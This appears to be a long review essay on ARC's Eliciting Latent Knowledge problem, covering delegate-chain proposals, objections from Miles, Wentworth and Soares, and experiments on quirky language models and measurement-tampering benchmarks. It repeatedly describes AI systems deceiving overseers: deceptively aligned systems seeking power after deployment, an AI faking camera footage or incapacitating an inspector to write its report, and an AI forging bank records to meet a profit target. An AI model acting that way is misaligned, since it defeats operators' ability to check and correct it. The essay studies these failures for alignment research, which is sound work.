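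This can lead to different answers about the same technology. Suppose Alice asks Bob for a random number and he says 7. People have no explanation for his choice except chance, so the reporter may call it chance even if tiny machines in Bob's brain influenced it. But if she asks for the capital of France and he says "Paris", people would explain his answer by saying he learned it. If a machine has replaced the part of his brain that remembers such facts, the reporter would be clearly wrong to say he gave the answer because he learned it at school.

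Looking for the ordinary explanation also helps when the AI doesn't share a human concept. An AI that represents the world as constantly changing physical fields should still say that the chair in the room at 7:06 is the one that was there at 7:05, because that is why the chair looks the same at both times. If someone replaced the chair piece by piece during that minute, people could argue about whether it is still the same chair, but the claim that it looks the same because nothing has happened to it would be plainly false.

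Sometimes the explanation has to go back further. If an AI assembles a strawberry from scratch, the result may not clearly count as one. An ordinary strawberry came from a plant, which grew from a seed, which came from another strawberry, and so on back to a plant that existed before the AI did anything unusual. The assembled one has no such history. Christiano and colleagues hope to check in a similar way whether people's thinking about what they want has gone wrong, by following a chain of people in which each one is easy to compare with the next.

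### A chain of delegates

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* calls its procedure for scoring futures indirect normativity. The AI's goal refers to a process people would use to work out what is good, without specifying the result. Someone today can't evaluate the far future, but she can evaluate the next 24 hours and decide how much she would trust the person she would be at the end of them.

Suppose the AI is deciding whether to lock a door. Let *H*₁ be the owner tomorrow if the AI locks the door, and *H*₁′ the owner tomorrow if it doesn't. Today's owner learns from the reporter that *H*₁′ will have missed a meal and *H*₁ will not, so she would rather leave further decisions to *H*₁. She doesn't try to work out the long-run effects of locking the door.

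In the full procedure, the owner chooses her favourite delegate, *H*₁, from all the people in all the futures that the AI is considering. This will usually be a slightly later version of herself, but she can choose someone wiser, or someone else if she is about to die. *H*₁ chooses *H*₂ from the same set of futures, *H*₂ chooses *H*₃, and so on for a long time. The AI predicts what each delegate would say, so it doesn't have to wait for them to exist. It then picks its next action based on how much the last delegate would like it. The later delegates may have learned enough to judge the far future, so through them the owner can have a say in it now.

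The real future is uncertain, so each *H* would have to be a probability distribution over people. The next distribution would be the one with the highest expected value, as judged by a random member of the current one. Members may want different things and measure value on different scales, so somebody has to decide how to combine their judgements. Christiano and colleagues believe this is possible but don't say how. They list four assumptions that are critical for the proposal:

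- It is relatively easy to keep people safe and fairly happy, even while the AI carries out complex plans to gain influence and keep its options open.
- People accept a future in which AI systems mostly wait for later humans to work out what is good and do only the basics until then, and doing the basics doesn't prevent the AI from acquiring resources.
- The AI can reason about what people want, and what they will later say, at least as well as the proposal itself does.
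- The people taking part are basically reasonable and can follow reasoning of the same difficulty.

The first two are close to what Christiano calls the strategy-stealing assumption, that an aligned AI can gain influence for people in the same ways an unaligned AI could gain it for itself. This may be false in a conflict. If an unaligned rival threatens the population, the aligned AI has to spend resources protecting people, while the rival has nobody to protect.

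The AI needs to predict very little of what somebody at the far end of the chain would think, which is the reply to the further objection that predicting this is impossible. People who end up with no power will be unhappy about that whatever else they believe, so the AI can keep them safe, gain influence on their behalf, and wait for their instructions. An unaligned AI faces a similar problem, because it has to gather resources for later copies of itself, which will gather resources for still later copies, so if no AI can plan that far ahead, the aligned one doesn't have to.

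Small errors at each handover could still add up until the last delegate wants something terrible. Christiano and colleagues consider this risk reasonable and essentially unavoidable, since people's daily choices already affect who they will be tomorrow. That seems right for gradual drift, but ordinary life doesn't include a powerful search through possible successors. A search for the most appealing delegate may turn up people who are appealing for bad reasons. Christiano and colleagues mention this danger in a footnote and suggest choosing a distribution over people instead of one favourite.

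### Manipulation that looks like chance

The owner can check whether tomorrow's version of herself has eaten or been shot, but she can't always tell whether someone has manipulated her. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a ten-second advertisement chosen by a brilliant marketer who wants as many paperclips as possible. Five years after watching it, the viewer decides that paperclips are wonderful and devotes her time to making them. She never notices anything wrong. Narrow elicitation doesn't help, because the advertisement's effect depends on things she doesn't understand, which the reporter may treat as chance.

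Their answer relies on manipulation being rare unless someone arranges it. Suppose there are 1,000 advertisements the viewer could have seen, and she has no preference among them today. In 999 of the resulting futures, she later thinks a world full of paperclips would be bad, and in one she thinks it would be wonderful. If the AI goes by what her later selves conclude on average, the manipulated one has almost no influence. Nobody has to discover how the advertisement works, or even that it is manipulative.

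Taking an average can also protect the wrong outcome. Suppose every atmosphere except the usual one drives people mad, too gradually for anyone to notice. An AI that compares many atmospheres will then find that staying sane is the unusual result. Christiano and colleagues would therefore let other evidence override the average, such as which atmosphere is closest to the conditions people are adapted to. They distinguish this from favouring whatever would happen by default, because the default may include an adversary's manipulation.

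The AI itself might also find it easier to make future people satisfied with very little than to serve them well. The proposed safeguard is to have each possible future evaluated by someone outside it, so that the AI can't improve its score by changing the people who live in that future.

To protect the viewer from the marketer, the AI has to say what would have happened if the marketer had chosen differently. The AI may know that a rival is trying to manipulate people but not know which options the rival considered. Christiano and colleagues think it fairly plausible that this problem will remain open after someone solves narrow ELK. I think this is the weakest part of the claim that solving ELK would be enough. ELK would give the owner an accurate view of each next day, but protecting her from slow manipulation depends on a separate idea that nobody has worked out in detail.

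### Do human concepts depend on human values?

The plan tries to learn human concepts first and leave human values for later. Miles (2022) argued that the two can't be separated, in a note titled *Learning Extensible Human Concepts Requires Human Values*, posted in *Robert Miles's Shortform*. He considered a dataset of factual questions, such as whether the diamond is on the pedestal, with no questions about what anyone should do. In a sufficiently strange situation, people would change their concepts, and how they changed them would depend on what they cared about. The dataset therefore can't show how to extend the concepts to such situations.

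Changes of this kind happen in ordinary life, as when librarians who have always counted printed books have to decide whether to count downloadable audiobooks. If they want to know how much shelf space they need, they should leave the audiobooks out. If they want to know how much their members read, they should probably include them. Years of correct counts of printed books would not show which purpose the librarians had in mind.

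The argument becomes stronger if we ask for guarantees. Suppose a method takes a set of easy cases with correct answers and always produces a reporter that never says "yes" when the true answer is "no", and that says "yes" in at least one case outside the easy set. That "yes" must be correct, so developers who started with 1,000 easy cases can add the new one and train again on 1,001. If they can always find a predictor that makes another step possible, they can repeat this until they have covered every case.

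The final reporter would then know how to apply human concepts in situations that no human has imagined. Suppose an operation turns a dog's body into its mirror image, down to the molecules. Every organ looks healthy, but the dog starves because its body can't use ordinary food. Mirror-imaging a diamond would make no difference to its owner. To know that it shouldn't call the dog "healthy" but can still call the diamond "in the vault", the reporter seems to need to know what people want from dogs and diamonds. But every label in the data was about a plain fact. The conclusion of the argument is that no method can offer both guarantees from a limited set of easy cases. This is not a proof, since it relies on intuition to rule out the final reporter.

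There are several objections to this conclusion. It relies on the strong assumption that another step is always possible. Repeated training can't create information missing from the data, so the process may stall. The process could also continue forever and still miss most cases. For example, each round might extend the reporter's answers to videos one second longer than before, without ever reaching a new kind of tampering. A realistic guarantee would also allow some errors, which later rounds would treat as facts. If each added answer independently has a 99% chance of being right, the chance that 100 of them are all right is about 37%.

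A reply more specific to ELK is that the argument gets its surprising result from cases in which the meaning of the question depends on what people want, and narrow elicitation excludes these cases. The reporter can answer "unclear", and the AI can choose a plan that avoids the ambiguity. A reporter would need knowledge of human values to find the exact boundary between clear and unclear cases, but a cautious reporter only has to recognise some of the clearest cases and can answer "unclear" to the rest. It will therefore reject some good plans, and if it rejects too many, developers will prefer a less cautious system.

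The owner of the mirror-image dog may not think to ask about the handedness of its molecules, but she can ask about consequences she understands, such as whether it will be alive and eating next month. I therefore find Miles's objection convincing against any method that promises to extend human concepts to every possible situation, but much less so against narrow elicitation. The owner does have to ask about a period long enough for the harm to appear, since the dog may still look fine after 24 hours.

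### A system that behaves well only in training

Even if every score in step 3 is right, step 4 can still produce a deceptively aligned system, which seeks power once developers deploy it. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that this could happen even if developers carried out the plan perfectly.

They expect the techniques that solve ELK to apply directly to this problem. In both cases, two models get the same score in training, and developers need a penalty that favours the honest one. They also suggest using imitative generalization, as in step 1, to get an agent's knowledge without the agent.

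However, a penalty that reliably selects the translator might do nothing to select a system with good aims. The penalties for reporters rely on differences in how translation and simulation work, such as the translator's ability to reuse what the predictor has already inferred. There is no obvious reason why a system with good aims should be faster or simpler than one with bad aims.

A solution to ELK could still help developers detect a deceptive system. It would apply to any model that gained knowledge through gradient descent, including an agent without a separate predictor. Developers could ask the system whether people will still control their own institutions a year after it starts work. They would need only the system's prediction and would not have to know its goals. But they would need to be sure that the deceptive part of the system had not influenced the answer.

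### When the predictor trains a model of its own

Most of the ELK report deals with predictors that make inferences in an unfamiliar model. A trained predictor might also do some learning itself. For example, after inferring which objects are in the vault, it might train a small special-purpose model to simulate quickly how they interact. That inner model could contain information that a reporter trained on the outer predictor can't read. To extract it, the reporter would have to solve a small version of ELK inside the predictor for each new case. An efficient method for ELK should not slow the predictor down much, because the predictor is already solving a learning problem for each case.

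The difficulty is getting the outer reporter to use a careful method for ELK. It could instead use plain gradient descent to train an inner reporter that answers as a person would. Christiano and colleagues call this the meta-human-simulator. Training does not favor the careful method if plain gradient descent scores just as well.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* suggests three preliminary responses to the possibility that the predictor contains its own learning process. First, developers could use imitative generalization to find this inner process and show it to people, who would apply ELK to it themselves and use the results to train the outer reporter. Second, developers could ask for a certificate, meaning evidence that an answer is good, such as proof that it comes from the fastest function that answers a wide range of questions well. The reporter might then have to run a careful search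 on the inner model to produce this evidence. Third, a good enough method for ELK might work without changes. For example, a penalty on reading values that the predictor computes late might also encourage an inner reporter to read early values, although the paper describes this as not particularly plausible for any penalty it considers.

A predictor could also use an inner model to make plans. For example, it might use the model to decide which calculations on a scratchpad will lead to the best forecast. Both the inner model and the calculations may contain hidden knowledge, so one large ELK problem becomes two smaller ones. Imitative generalization might help by finding the inner model directly, since it should be simpler than the predictor that contains it.

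Christiano and colleagues are more sceptical about leaving the method unchanged here. A powerful system that reasons about how to score well can probably tell whether a question could have appeared in training, and may answer quite differently if it could not have. This resembles deceptive alignment, but affects the reporter that was meant to help detect deception. The system might even design a new kind of AI on its scratchpad. They leave the alignment of such an AI to future people and AI systems, and ask only that the original system be motivated to work on it. They believe imitative generalization would clearly achieve this, but are unsure about the other two responses.

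"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" starts with ontology identification because this recursive approach needs a base case. It is hard to encourage an inner process to use a solution that nobody has found yet. The paper estimates that ontology identification might be 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty, a wide range because little is known about the other cases. Solving it would leave an equal amount of work on ELK if the share is 50%, and nineteen times as much if it is 5%. Both figures are shares of the difficulty of ELK, so they don't measure how much of alignment would remain.

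Christiano and colleagues also list problems that they set aside but other alignment researchers work on. Besides the incoherence of human values and the concept of agency, these include the incentives of powerful optimisers, corrigibility (roughly, a system's willingness to let people correct it), milder forms of optimisation, the design of a philosophically competent reasoner, decision theory and counterfactuals, and what it means to be honest or to understand a model. They expect some of these to come up again during work on ELK, and think they will be easier to solve once there is a concrete need for a solution. Counterfactuals have already come up in the proposed defence against the paperclip advertisement. They had not seen another approach to alignment that needed counterfactuals for similar reasons, so they did not know whether existing work on them would help.

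## Do these arguments show that the plans share one bottleneck?

In the strict sense, a plan reduces to ELK if adding a working ELK method would make the plan succeed. Christiano and colleagues argued for something weaker, that each plan would leave ELK unsolved even if its other problems were solved. This shows that each plan lacks a solution to ELK, but a plan could still fail because of its other problems after ELK was solved.

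The difference affects how much solving ELK would help. Suppose a plan needs solutions to ELK and several other problems, and ELK has a 50% chance of being solved, independent of the others. If the chance of solving all the others is 90%, solving ELK raises the plan's chance of success from 45% to 90%. If that chance is 10%, solving ELK raises the plan's chance of success from 5% to 10%. The plan needs a solution to ELK in both cases, but we would normally call ELK the bottleneck only in the first.

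The reverse is easier to show. If debate gave the right answer to every plain question that the predictor can answer, at an acceptable cost, developers could use its verdicts as the reporter's answers, and they would have solved ELK. The same goes for any other plan, so none can answer these questions reliably without solving ELK. But this is almost true by definition, and a vague enough problem, such as how to build "AI systems that do what we want", will turn up in every plan.

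ELK is more specific than that because the same failure recurs. Two ways of answering agree wherever people can check and disagree elsewhere, and the method has no rule for choosing between them. Debate and amplification have this problem with the labels that assisted people produce, imitative generalization has it when people adopt a model they can't read, and interpretability has it when two readings fit the same network. The problem also arises outside these plans. Even if a psychologist worked out exactly what people want and wrote it down in human terms, developers would still have to find out what those terms correspond to in the AI's own model before they could give it to the AI as a goal. If they could do that, they could also ask the AI what it knows, and might need less of the psychologist's theory.

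The comparison is less fair to debate and amplification in one respect. Christiano and colleagues use them to help a person label data for a reporter, but mention in a footnote that the procedure could instead produce an aligned AI that runs the vault in the person's place. If such an AI used only knowledge that people and their assistants can check, it wouldn't be hiding anything. It would still fail ARC's test, because it would protect the diamond less well than the unaligned benchmark.

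### What a perfect reporter would leave undone

We can apply the strict test by imagining each plan with a reporter that always answers plain questions truthfully, according to what the model knows, and asking what could still go wrong.

| Plan | What a perfect reporter would supply | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | True answers about facts a model knows, such as whether the picture at the end of the debate is genuine | Errors that neither debater can locate; debaters who never learn to play well; a judge with mistaken standards |
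| Amplification | True answers to the simplest subquestions | People split a question up badly; small errors grow from round to round |
| Imitative generalization | The link between an opaque *Z* and concepts such as "diamond" | The search misses the best *Z*; *Z* is too long for anyone to judge |
| Mechanistic interpretability | Correct readings for the questions the reporter can answer | Nobody learns how the network reaches its conclusions, or what its unfamiliar concepts are |

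None of the four passes as a complete plan. Interpretability comes closest, and it passes if its only purpose is to find plain facts, such as where the diamond is.

A reporter would not eliminate obfuscated arguments, in which neither debater can locate the flaw, because it can only report what a model knows and neither model knows which step is wrong. But it may make the flaw harmless. In the cases that worried Barnes and Christiano, both debaters knew that the conclusion was false, so the judge could ask a debater's reporter whether the conclusion is true, hear "no", and ignore the long argument for it.

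At that point the judge is relying on the ELK reporter's answer instead of the debate. If the debaters don't know whether the conclusion is true, the reporter can't settle it, and the judge has only the argument to go on. So a solution to ELK would replace debate on questions a model can already answer, but it wouldn't solve the problem of obfuscation on questions that still have to be worked out.

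### If honesty or human concepts come for free

Christiano and colleagues name two hopes that they think optimists about alignment implicitly rely on. The first is that "ELK will end up being easy, even for arbitrarily intelligent AIs". Training on easy questions might produce honest answers to hard ones, or some other practical method might work. In either case, the mismatch between human and AI concepts would never cause trouble.

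This hope depends on the worst case not happening. Machine learning offers a precedent for such optimism. The no-free-lunch theorems prove that no learning method does better than any other on average over all possible patterns in the data, but learning works anyway because the patterns in the real world are unusually regular. The human simulator might likewise be a possible result of training that never occurs in practice. However, we have seen many predictions succeed, whereas we can confirm that an answer is honest only when somebody already knows what happened.

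The labels alone don't determine the right answer in a new case. A comment on *Implications of automated ontology identification*, a post about whether a machine could extend human concepts from a limited set of easy cases, describes how to construct a counterexample by finding two settings with the same easy cases but different right answers to a new one. In the vault, suppose the predictor's 38th variable is off in every easy case. In one setting it stands for a new lamp, and in the other for a screen in front of the camera. When it switches on for the first time, the diamond is safe in the first setting and may be gone in the second. A reporter that must never wrongly say "safe" can't say it here unless something other than the labels indicates what the variable stands for. The first hope therefore depends on the biases of the training procedure or the structure of the model.

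In a footnote, Christiano and colleagues at ARC say that optimistic stories in which AI thinks in familiar ways are plausible, but that nobody knows enough to be confident in them. They also expect theory to improve the odds of success, because experimenters will know what to measure if researchers have already worked out a failure on paper, and because a list of alternative training methods would save time if experiments showed the usual ones failing.

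Wentworth offers a reason to expect shared concepts. According to his natural abstraction hypothesis, some ways of summarising the world are so useful that very different minds will arrive at them. Temperature, for example, replaces the motions of an enormous number of molecules with one number, which is enough for most predictions about how a gas will behave. *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024) compares two worlds. If the hypothesis basically works, "the bulk of human concepts can be faithfully and robustly translated" into a strong AI's terms, and the translation isn't very long. If it fails badly, a translation might be too long to fit inside the AI. Instructions would then lose their meaning, interpretability would yield only rough correlations, and Wentworth would consider a 99% chance of catastrophe reasonable. He gives this second world a probability of about 10–20%.

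Yudkowsky replied that he also expects some overlap, at least in the parts of an AI's model that simply predict nature. He wouldn't be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons there. He expects less overlap in concepts about what one can do with things, and the least in concepts that depend on the mind using them, such as "easy to understand". An AI might have seven categories for the methods that work on a problem and no concept that corresponds to effort.

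The concept of a diamond is more like the concept of an electron than like ease of understanding, so there is some hope for the SmartVault even on Yudkowsky's view. There is less hope for the larger plan of having people judge whether they trust their future selves, because that plan involves questions about manipulation and good judgement.

Shared concepts wouldn't favor one of the two reporters over the other either. If an AI predicts people well, "what the owner will believe about the diamond" may be as natural a concept as "where the diamond is". Both could have short descriptions, and both fit the easy cases. But telling two compact concepts apart should be much easier than finding one of them in a mass of correlations.

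The idea of natural abstractions doesn't refute the insufficiency claim as long as some plausible model has alien concepts. If no capable model had them, debate on its own would still be insufficient, but a modest addition might fix it. That would be a result about ELK rather than a way of doing without it. In *Trying to understand John Wentworth's research agenda*, someone evaluating Wentworth's grant application summarizes his work, in deliberately crude terms, as ontology identification.

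### Weaker systems first

The second hope is that weaker systems can help humanity reach a more stable position, for example by solving alignment, before ELK becomes a problem for superintelligent systems. Until then, developers would train only these weaker systems, using methods such as debate, and perhaps interpretability to reduce the risk of deceptive alignment.

On this view, the insufficiency claim is true, but nobody needs a worst-case solution yet. The view depends on there being a period when AI systems are good enough to do alignment research but don't rely on knowledge that people can't follow. That period could be short, so ARC's reason for studying the worst case applies here too.

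Christiano and colleagues argue that work on ELK helps even if this hope is right. Its main benefit would be to show when developers can't safely train a model on a subtask "end to end", meaning on final results alone. For example, an AI research assistant might work in checkable steps, one of which predicts whether an experiment will succeed. If developers train that step only on the outcomes of past experiments, its predictions may draw on knowledge nobody can inspect, and so may every conclusion that uses them. Research done now also leaves less for AI systems to do later, which matters if their abilities are uneven and they need close supervision.

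At least one recent plan of this kind, the 2025 safety case by Buhl and colleagues, allows for the problem as one way it could fail.

Wentworth doubts the second hope for a reason that has little to do with ELK. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), his best guess is that Christiano thinks solutions are generally easy to check, which would make it reasonable to delegate alignment research to AI. Wentworth thinks the opposite. If he closely studied an ordinary object in his house, such as his keyboard or refrigerator, he would expect to find flaws that make his life worse and he would gladly have paid to avoid. He didn't know to look for them when he bought it, so the manufacturer had little reason to fix them. He expects AI-written alignment research to have the same kind of flaws, and he thinks amplification makes this worse because everyone in the tree delegates to others.

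An honest reporter would be only a partial remedy, because it could truthfully answer whether the refrigerator rattles at night only if the buyer thought to ask. In an example from the discussion below the post, 100 workers build an expensive product that fails if any one part is faulty. When it fails, the worker who made one connector still can't tell whether she did her job correctly. Eliciting latent knowledge can't help her if no model has that information either.

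Others in the discussion are less pessimistic. A mathematical proof is easier to check than an air conditioner, so people could delegate theoretical work first. A good reviewer also sends back anything she can't follow, so a mistake gets past her only when she feels sure the result is correct. Suppose she reviews 1,000 results, sends back 300 and accepts 700, of which 14 contain such a mistake. A project with enough safety margin could still succeed despite those 14 mistakes, unless one of them is in the argument that the next AI system is safe.

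Wentworth gives almost no chance that Christiano is right about checking, but a significant chance that people could still successfully delegate most alignment work. If Wentworth is right that people often don't know what to look for, delegation could fail even with a perfect solution to ELK.

### Plans that people can follow

Some developers might prefer to give up performance. They could refuse to let an AI choose plans that nobody understands, or use whatever resources it takes to explain the predictor's knowledge. Either way, they reject the requirement that a solution be competitive. This objection weakens the insufficiency claim more than the two hopes do, because the counterexample to debate depends on a limited budget. It leaves only a claim about methods that work within such a budget.

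Christiano and colleagues at ARC reply that they want to remove the economic incentive to build AI systems that choose incomprehensible plans, because they doubt that everyone would refuse to build them. Even an agreement that each developer would probably keep may not be enough. If 20 developers each independently have a 95% chance of keeping it, the chance that all of them do is only about 36%. But whether developers comply depends on laws and enforcement as much as on technology. A government that could reliably detect and stop violations would weaken ARC's case without any progress on ELK.

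Refusing incomprehensible plans is also hard, because a plan that is easy to understand in outline can have details that people can't follow. "Update the camera's software" is a simple plan, but the update may contain a million lines of code written by the AI. Sending someone to inspect the vault helps only if the inspector's report is genuine. Christiano and colleagues treat the inspector as one more sensor, and they worry most about the case where the AI incapacitates the inspector and writes the report itself.

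They had not met anyone who would accept ELK never being solved. In their example, AI systems are building a complicated factory in Tanzania, and people can't tell whether it will make tiny drones designed to kill everyone. Anyone who trusts the factory anyway is hoping that the AI systems are benevolent. Refusing to build the factory avoids the need for ELK, but only if everyone else refuses too.

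In *On how various plans miss the hard bits* (2022), Nate Soares of MIRI considers Eric Drexler's related proposal to divide the work among separate AI services, none of which would pursue its own goals for the future. Soares expects the services to be either too limited to matter or powerful enough that one of them raises the whole alignment problem. He wrote most of the other side's lines in these dialogues himself, and warns that he has probably misunderstood some of the proposals.

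### A different hard part

Soares's hard bit is the sharp left turn, his term for a point at which an AI's abilities begin to generalise far beyond its training while its alignment does not. He compares this to human history. Evolution selected us for having offspring, but much of our power came later, from culture and textbooks instead of genes, and we used some of it to invent birth control.

Soares sees two problems for a plan that uses a reporter to catch bad behaviour so that developers can train it away. First, the AI may gain its new abilities by some route other than gradient descent, in which case further training may not correct it quickly enough. Second, its concepts may change too fast for the reporter to follow. Soares illustrates this with imagined scientists who scan the brains of mammals throughout evolution. They decode the visual cortex and keep up well as far as the primates.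 But once the animals invent language and abstract mathematics, the scientists' tools for visualising what an animal sees reveal little about its thoughts on topology. A reporter that did keep up would have to understand an alien mind, and developers would then have to keep a second powerful system honest. Soares concludes that the plan is "mostly just assuming its way out from under the hard problem".

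In his view, reliably directing a highly capable AI at any chosen goal would be an enormous advance, even if the goal were only to make as much diamond as possible. Truthful answers are harder to specify than diamonds because someone has to decide what an AI may leave out and which translations of its concepts would mislead people.

Christiano found this too vague to guide research. He had considered several ways an AI could gain abilities other than through external gradient descent. It might search for good ideas internally, reason about how to think better, or design new algorithms, and patterns of thought might spread inside it because they gain influence. He thought some of these were real problems, and the last potentially the trickiest, but none looked fatal to him. An AI that is aligned so far should try to think in ways that keep it aligned. He argued that if people had cared about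 the amount of human DNA in the universe, they would have steered culture towards that goal wherever they controlled it.

He also rejected the idea that the reporter is a separate AI that has to interpret a fully trained model. ARC wants to update the reporter along with the model. Given a good reporter before one small step of gradient descent, the task is to find a good one after it. He asked for a concrete example of a computation that would make this fail.

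Critics in the same discussion answered that the hard part may be turning a vague worry into a concrete problem, so a method that works only on concrete failures might never reach it. Christiano compared this objection to telling a cryptographer not to bother fixing a known way of intercepting messages because the real danger is an attack nobody has thought of. He agreed that a deeper problem might lie behind the examples, but thought researchers would learn about it by working on them.

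The dispute doesn't undermine the insufficiency claim, because Soares doesn't argue that debate or amplification would solve ELK. He regards work on other real problems as worthwhile, but he disputes how much of the difficulty ELK accounts for. Like ARC, he goes through many plans and finds one problem that most of them miss, though his is a different problem. If both sides are right, most plans leave at least two problems unsolved, and the fact that every plan leaves ELK unsolved doesn't show that ELK is the main obstacle.

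The two problems do overlap. Soares doubts that the natural abstractions approach will work, but he praises it because it could let people identify an AI's concepts even after its ontology changes. That is very close to what ARC wants from ontology identification.

*Truth and advantage*, a response to a draft essay on AI safety, argues that whether an AI can get more of what it wants by deceiving its operators is a fact about the world. If deception would help the AI, developers can change that fact, stop the AI from noticing it, or stop the AI from exploiting it. The response says the first option is as hard as alignment itself, and the second is difficult because truths are so connected that hiding one tends to require many more falsehoods. A perfect ELK reporter would achieve part of the first option, because the AI would no longer benefit from faking the footage if the owner could ask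 what happened and get a true answer. The AI might still benefit from deceiving her about things she would never think to ask.

### What it means to know

In the arguments against all four plans, a model knows something and fails to report it. Without a formal definition of knowledge, a critic can ask how anyone would establish that the model had that knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues also saw this difficulty in experiments with real models.

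Christiano and colleagues reply with a list of signs that together make a convincing case. Besides the requirements described earlier, such as a clear question about something in the world, the list covers how the model gets its results. Some feature of the model's computation should reliably correlate with the fact in question, and that correlation should reduce the model's error. In the particular case, the model's output should also score much better than it would if the reporter's answer were true.

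Suppose a robber takes the diamond and leaves a screen in front of the camera, and the screen will flicker at 3 a.m. The predictor forecasts the flicker. If the diamond were still there and the camera had a clear view of it, there would be no flicker and the forecast would score badly. A report that nothing has happened therefore contradicts something the forecast depends on.

These signs are less useful when the fake is perfect. If the footage will be the same whether or not the robber takes the diamond, the predictor can't improve its forecast by keeping track of the theft. It may know about the theft anyway, because it models the whole room, but its score provides no evidence of that. Christiano and colleagues don't claim that knowledge requires these signs, or that having all of them proves knowledge beyond dispute.

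They also discuss a case in which the human concept is mistaken. An AI understands that viruses cause flu, while people blame miasma, or bad air. When ten guests fall ill after a party, people infer that miasma was present. Ideally the reporter would agree, since "miasma" refers to something real that makes illnesses cluster. If someone had poisoned the guests instead, the reporter should say that there was no miasma, even though the pattern of illness looks the same. But they wouldn't count a wrong answer about miasma as a failure of an ELK method, because the concept is too confused to have clear right answers.

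Critics who think the term "a model's knowledge" is too unclear can therefore reject many borderline cases without undermining the insufficiency claim, which needs only one clear failure for each plan. The missing definition is a more serious problem for the strict test, because a formal reduction would have to define a perfect reporter. Christiano and colleagues offer only the intuition that the direct translator should link the predictor's concepts to reality and then reality to human concepts. They can't say precisely what those links are or why we should expect them to exist, and they don't expect a formal definition of the problem until someone has solved it.

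## What have experiments on language models shown?

In ARC's hard case, people can't check the answer, and the model holds the relevant knowledge in concepts that people don't share. Researchers testing the full case would have no known answers to score the results against, so they drop at least one of these conditions. Some ask questions with known answers and withhold those answers from the method they are testing. Others teach a model a fact and test whether someone else can extract it.

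### Alice, Bob and a vault made of code

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, trained models to answer yes-or-no questions correctly when the prompt contains the name Alice and to make a particular mistake when it contains the name Bob. In the addition task, the mistake is to accept a sum only if its first digit is one too high. When the question is whether a city is the capital of its region, the mistake is to say yes if it is the region's largest city. They trained each of eight base models, ranging from 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on each of 12 sets of questions, which produced 96 "quirky" models.

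The researchers then trained linear probes on the models' activations for Alice's easy questions and tested them on Bob's hard ones. A probe could fit the training labels by tracking either the correct answer or the answer the model is about to give, because these are the same when the name is Alice but can differ when it is Bob. This is a small version of the problem with ARC's two reporters, which also fit the same training data, except that the unwanted probe tracks the model's output rather than a person's beliefs.

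Mallen and colleagues measured success by AUROC, the chance that a probe gives a randomly chosen true statement a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5. On the hard questions, a probe that had learned Bob's answers scored 0.53 against the truth, and a probe that had learned the truth from Alice scored 0.87. The best probe that had seen only Alice's easy questions scored 0.79 on Bob's hard ones, closing about 75% of the gap between those two scores. Without the increase in difficulty, the best method closed 89% of the corresponding gap.

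Probes in the middle layers usually followed the truth, but probes in later layers sometimes copied the model's answer. Mallen and colleagues therefore recommend the earliest layer where a probe does nearly as well on its training questions as it does at the best layer. Anyone can apply this rule without knowing about Bob, but the researchers arrived at it partly by seeing which layers worked on Bob's questions, which someone with ARC's problem couldn't do. Contrast-consistent search needs no labels, so it can use the harder questions too, but this didn't help. It recovered 54% of the gap when given only the easy questions and 15% when given all of them.

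The truths in these tasks are plain facts about subjects such as arithmetic and geography. Mallen and colleagues explain that they didn't use questions human experts really struggle with because they would have had no correct answers to measure progress against.

The closest test of the SmartVault is a set of short Python programs. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) represents the vault as a list that starts with a diamond in it. A protector and a robber each run some code on the list, and the program then takes three measurements: how shiny the shiniest object is, how hard the hardest one is, and whether the word "Diamond" appears when it prints the contents. In one example, the protector overwrites the functions behind the shininess and printing measurements, and the robber then replaces the diamond with a rock of the same hardness.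 All three measurements therefore look right even though the diamond is gone.

The training data contain 5,000 trusted programs, whose actions are too simple to fake the measurements, and 20,000 programs with harder actions. In 10% of the harder programs, all three measurements are positive although the diamond is missing. A model with 350 million parameters learns to predict the measurements. The researchers then try to turn it into a detector that tells real successes from faked ones, without using true labels for the harder programs. A detector that only learned to predict whether all three measurements will be positive would classify every trusted program correctly but mistake every fake for a real success, much like a human simulator that models someone who always believes the sensors.

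Four methods beat the simple baselines of fine-tuning the model on the trusted programs or on the measurements. One of the four learns to recognise tampering from failed attempts, where the measurements contradict one another. Roger and colleagues contradict themselves on whether the four methods come close to matching a probe trained on true labels. They say in a summary table that the methods do, and in the main text that they don't.

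Another of their datasets consists of stories about an AI that has to make a certain profit and sometimes plans to forge the bank records instead. GPT-4 predicted what an auditor would find and judged whether the money would really be there. Probes trained on the simple, trusted stories generalised wrongly to the harder ones, scoring clearly below 0.5, which means they tended to rate faked profits as more genuine than real ones. Something about the forged stories apparently resembled the honest successes in training. Mallen and colleagues consider the whole benchmark less like the oversight of a capable model, because nobody had first checked that the models knew the truth.

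Also in 2023, *Weak-to-strong generalization*, by another team that included Burns, studied strong models trained on labels from a weaker supervisor. These labels contain errors, and the strong model can either reproduce the errors or rely on what it already knows. A model that reproduces them is like a human simulator, except that it simulates a simpler supervisor. Mallen and colleagues loosely based their measure, the share of a gap that a method recovers, on this work.

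### Labels that a model gives itself

If human labels are unreliable, developers could try to do without them. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, introduced internal coherence maximization (ICM), which looks for the set of labels that a pretrained model finds easiest to predict from one another. For a set of labelled examples *D*, the score is

*U*(*D*) = *α* × *P*(*D*) − *I*(*D*)

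The method calculates *P*(*D*) by adding up the log probabilities that the model assigns to each label, given all the other examples and their labels. *I*(*D*) counts contradictions, such as two different answers to a maths problem both labelled "true", and *α* sets the balance between the two terms.

The search starts from about eight examples with random labels. It picks an example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability, fixes any contradictions, and keeps the change if the score rises. Early on, it also keeps some changes that lower the score, so it doesn't get stuck. Wen and colleagues illustrate the scoring with statements that compare how harmless two things are. If "honesty is more harmless than lying" is true, then "writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests" is probably true, and the reversed statements are false. Each label makes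 the others more likely, so this set scores well.

They compared a model trained on ICM's labels with one trained on reference labels, and with contrast-consistent search (CCS):

| Task | Reference labels | ICM | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a maths problem correct? | 78.1% | 77.0% | 67.0% |
| Is this answer true, or a common misconception? | 92.0% | 90.9% | 63.0% |
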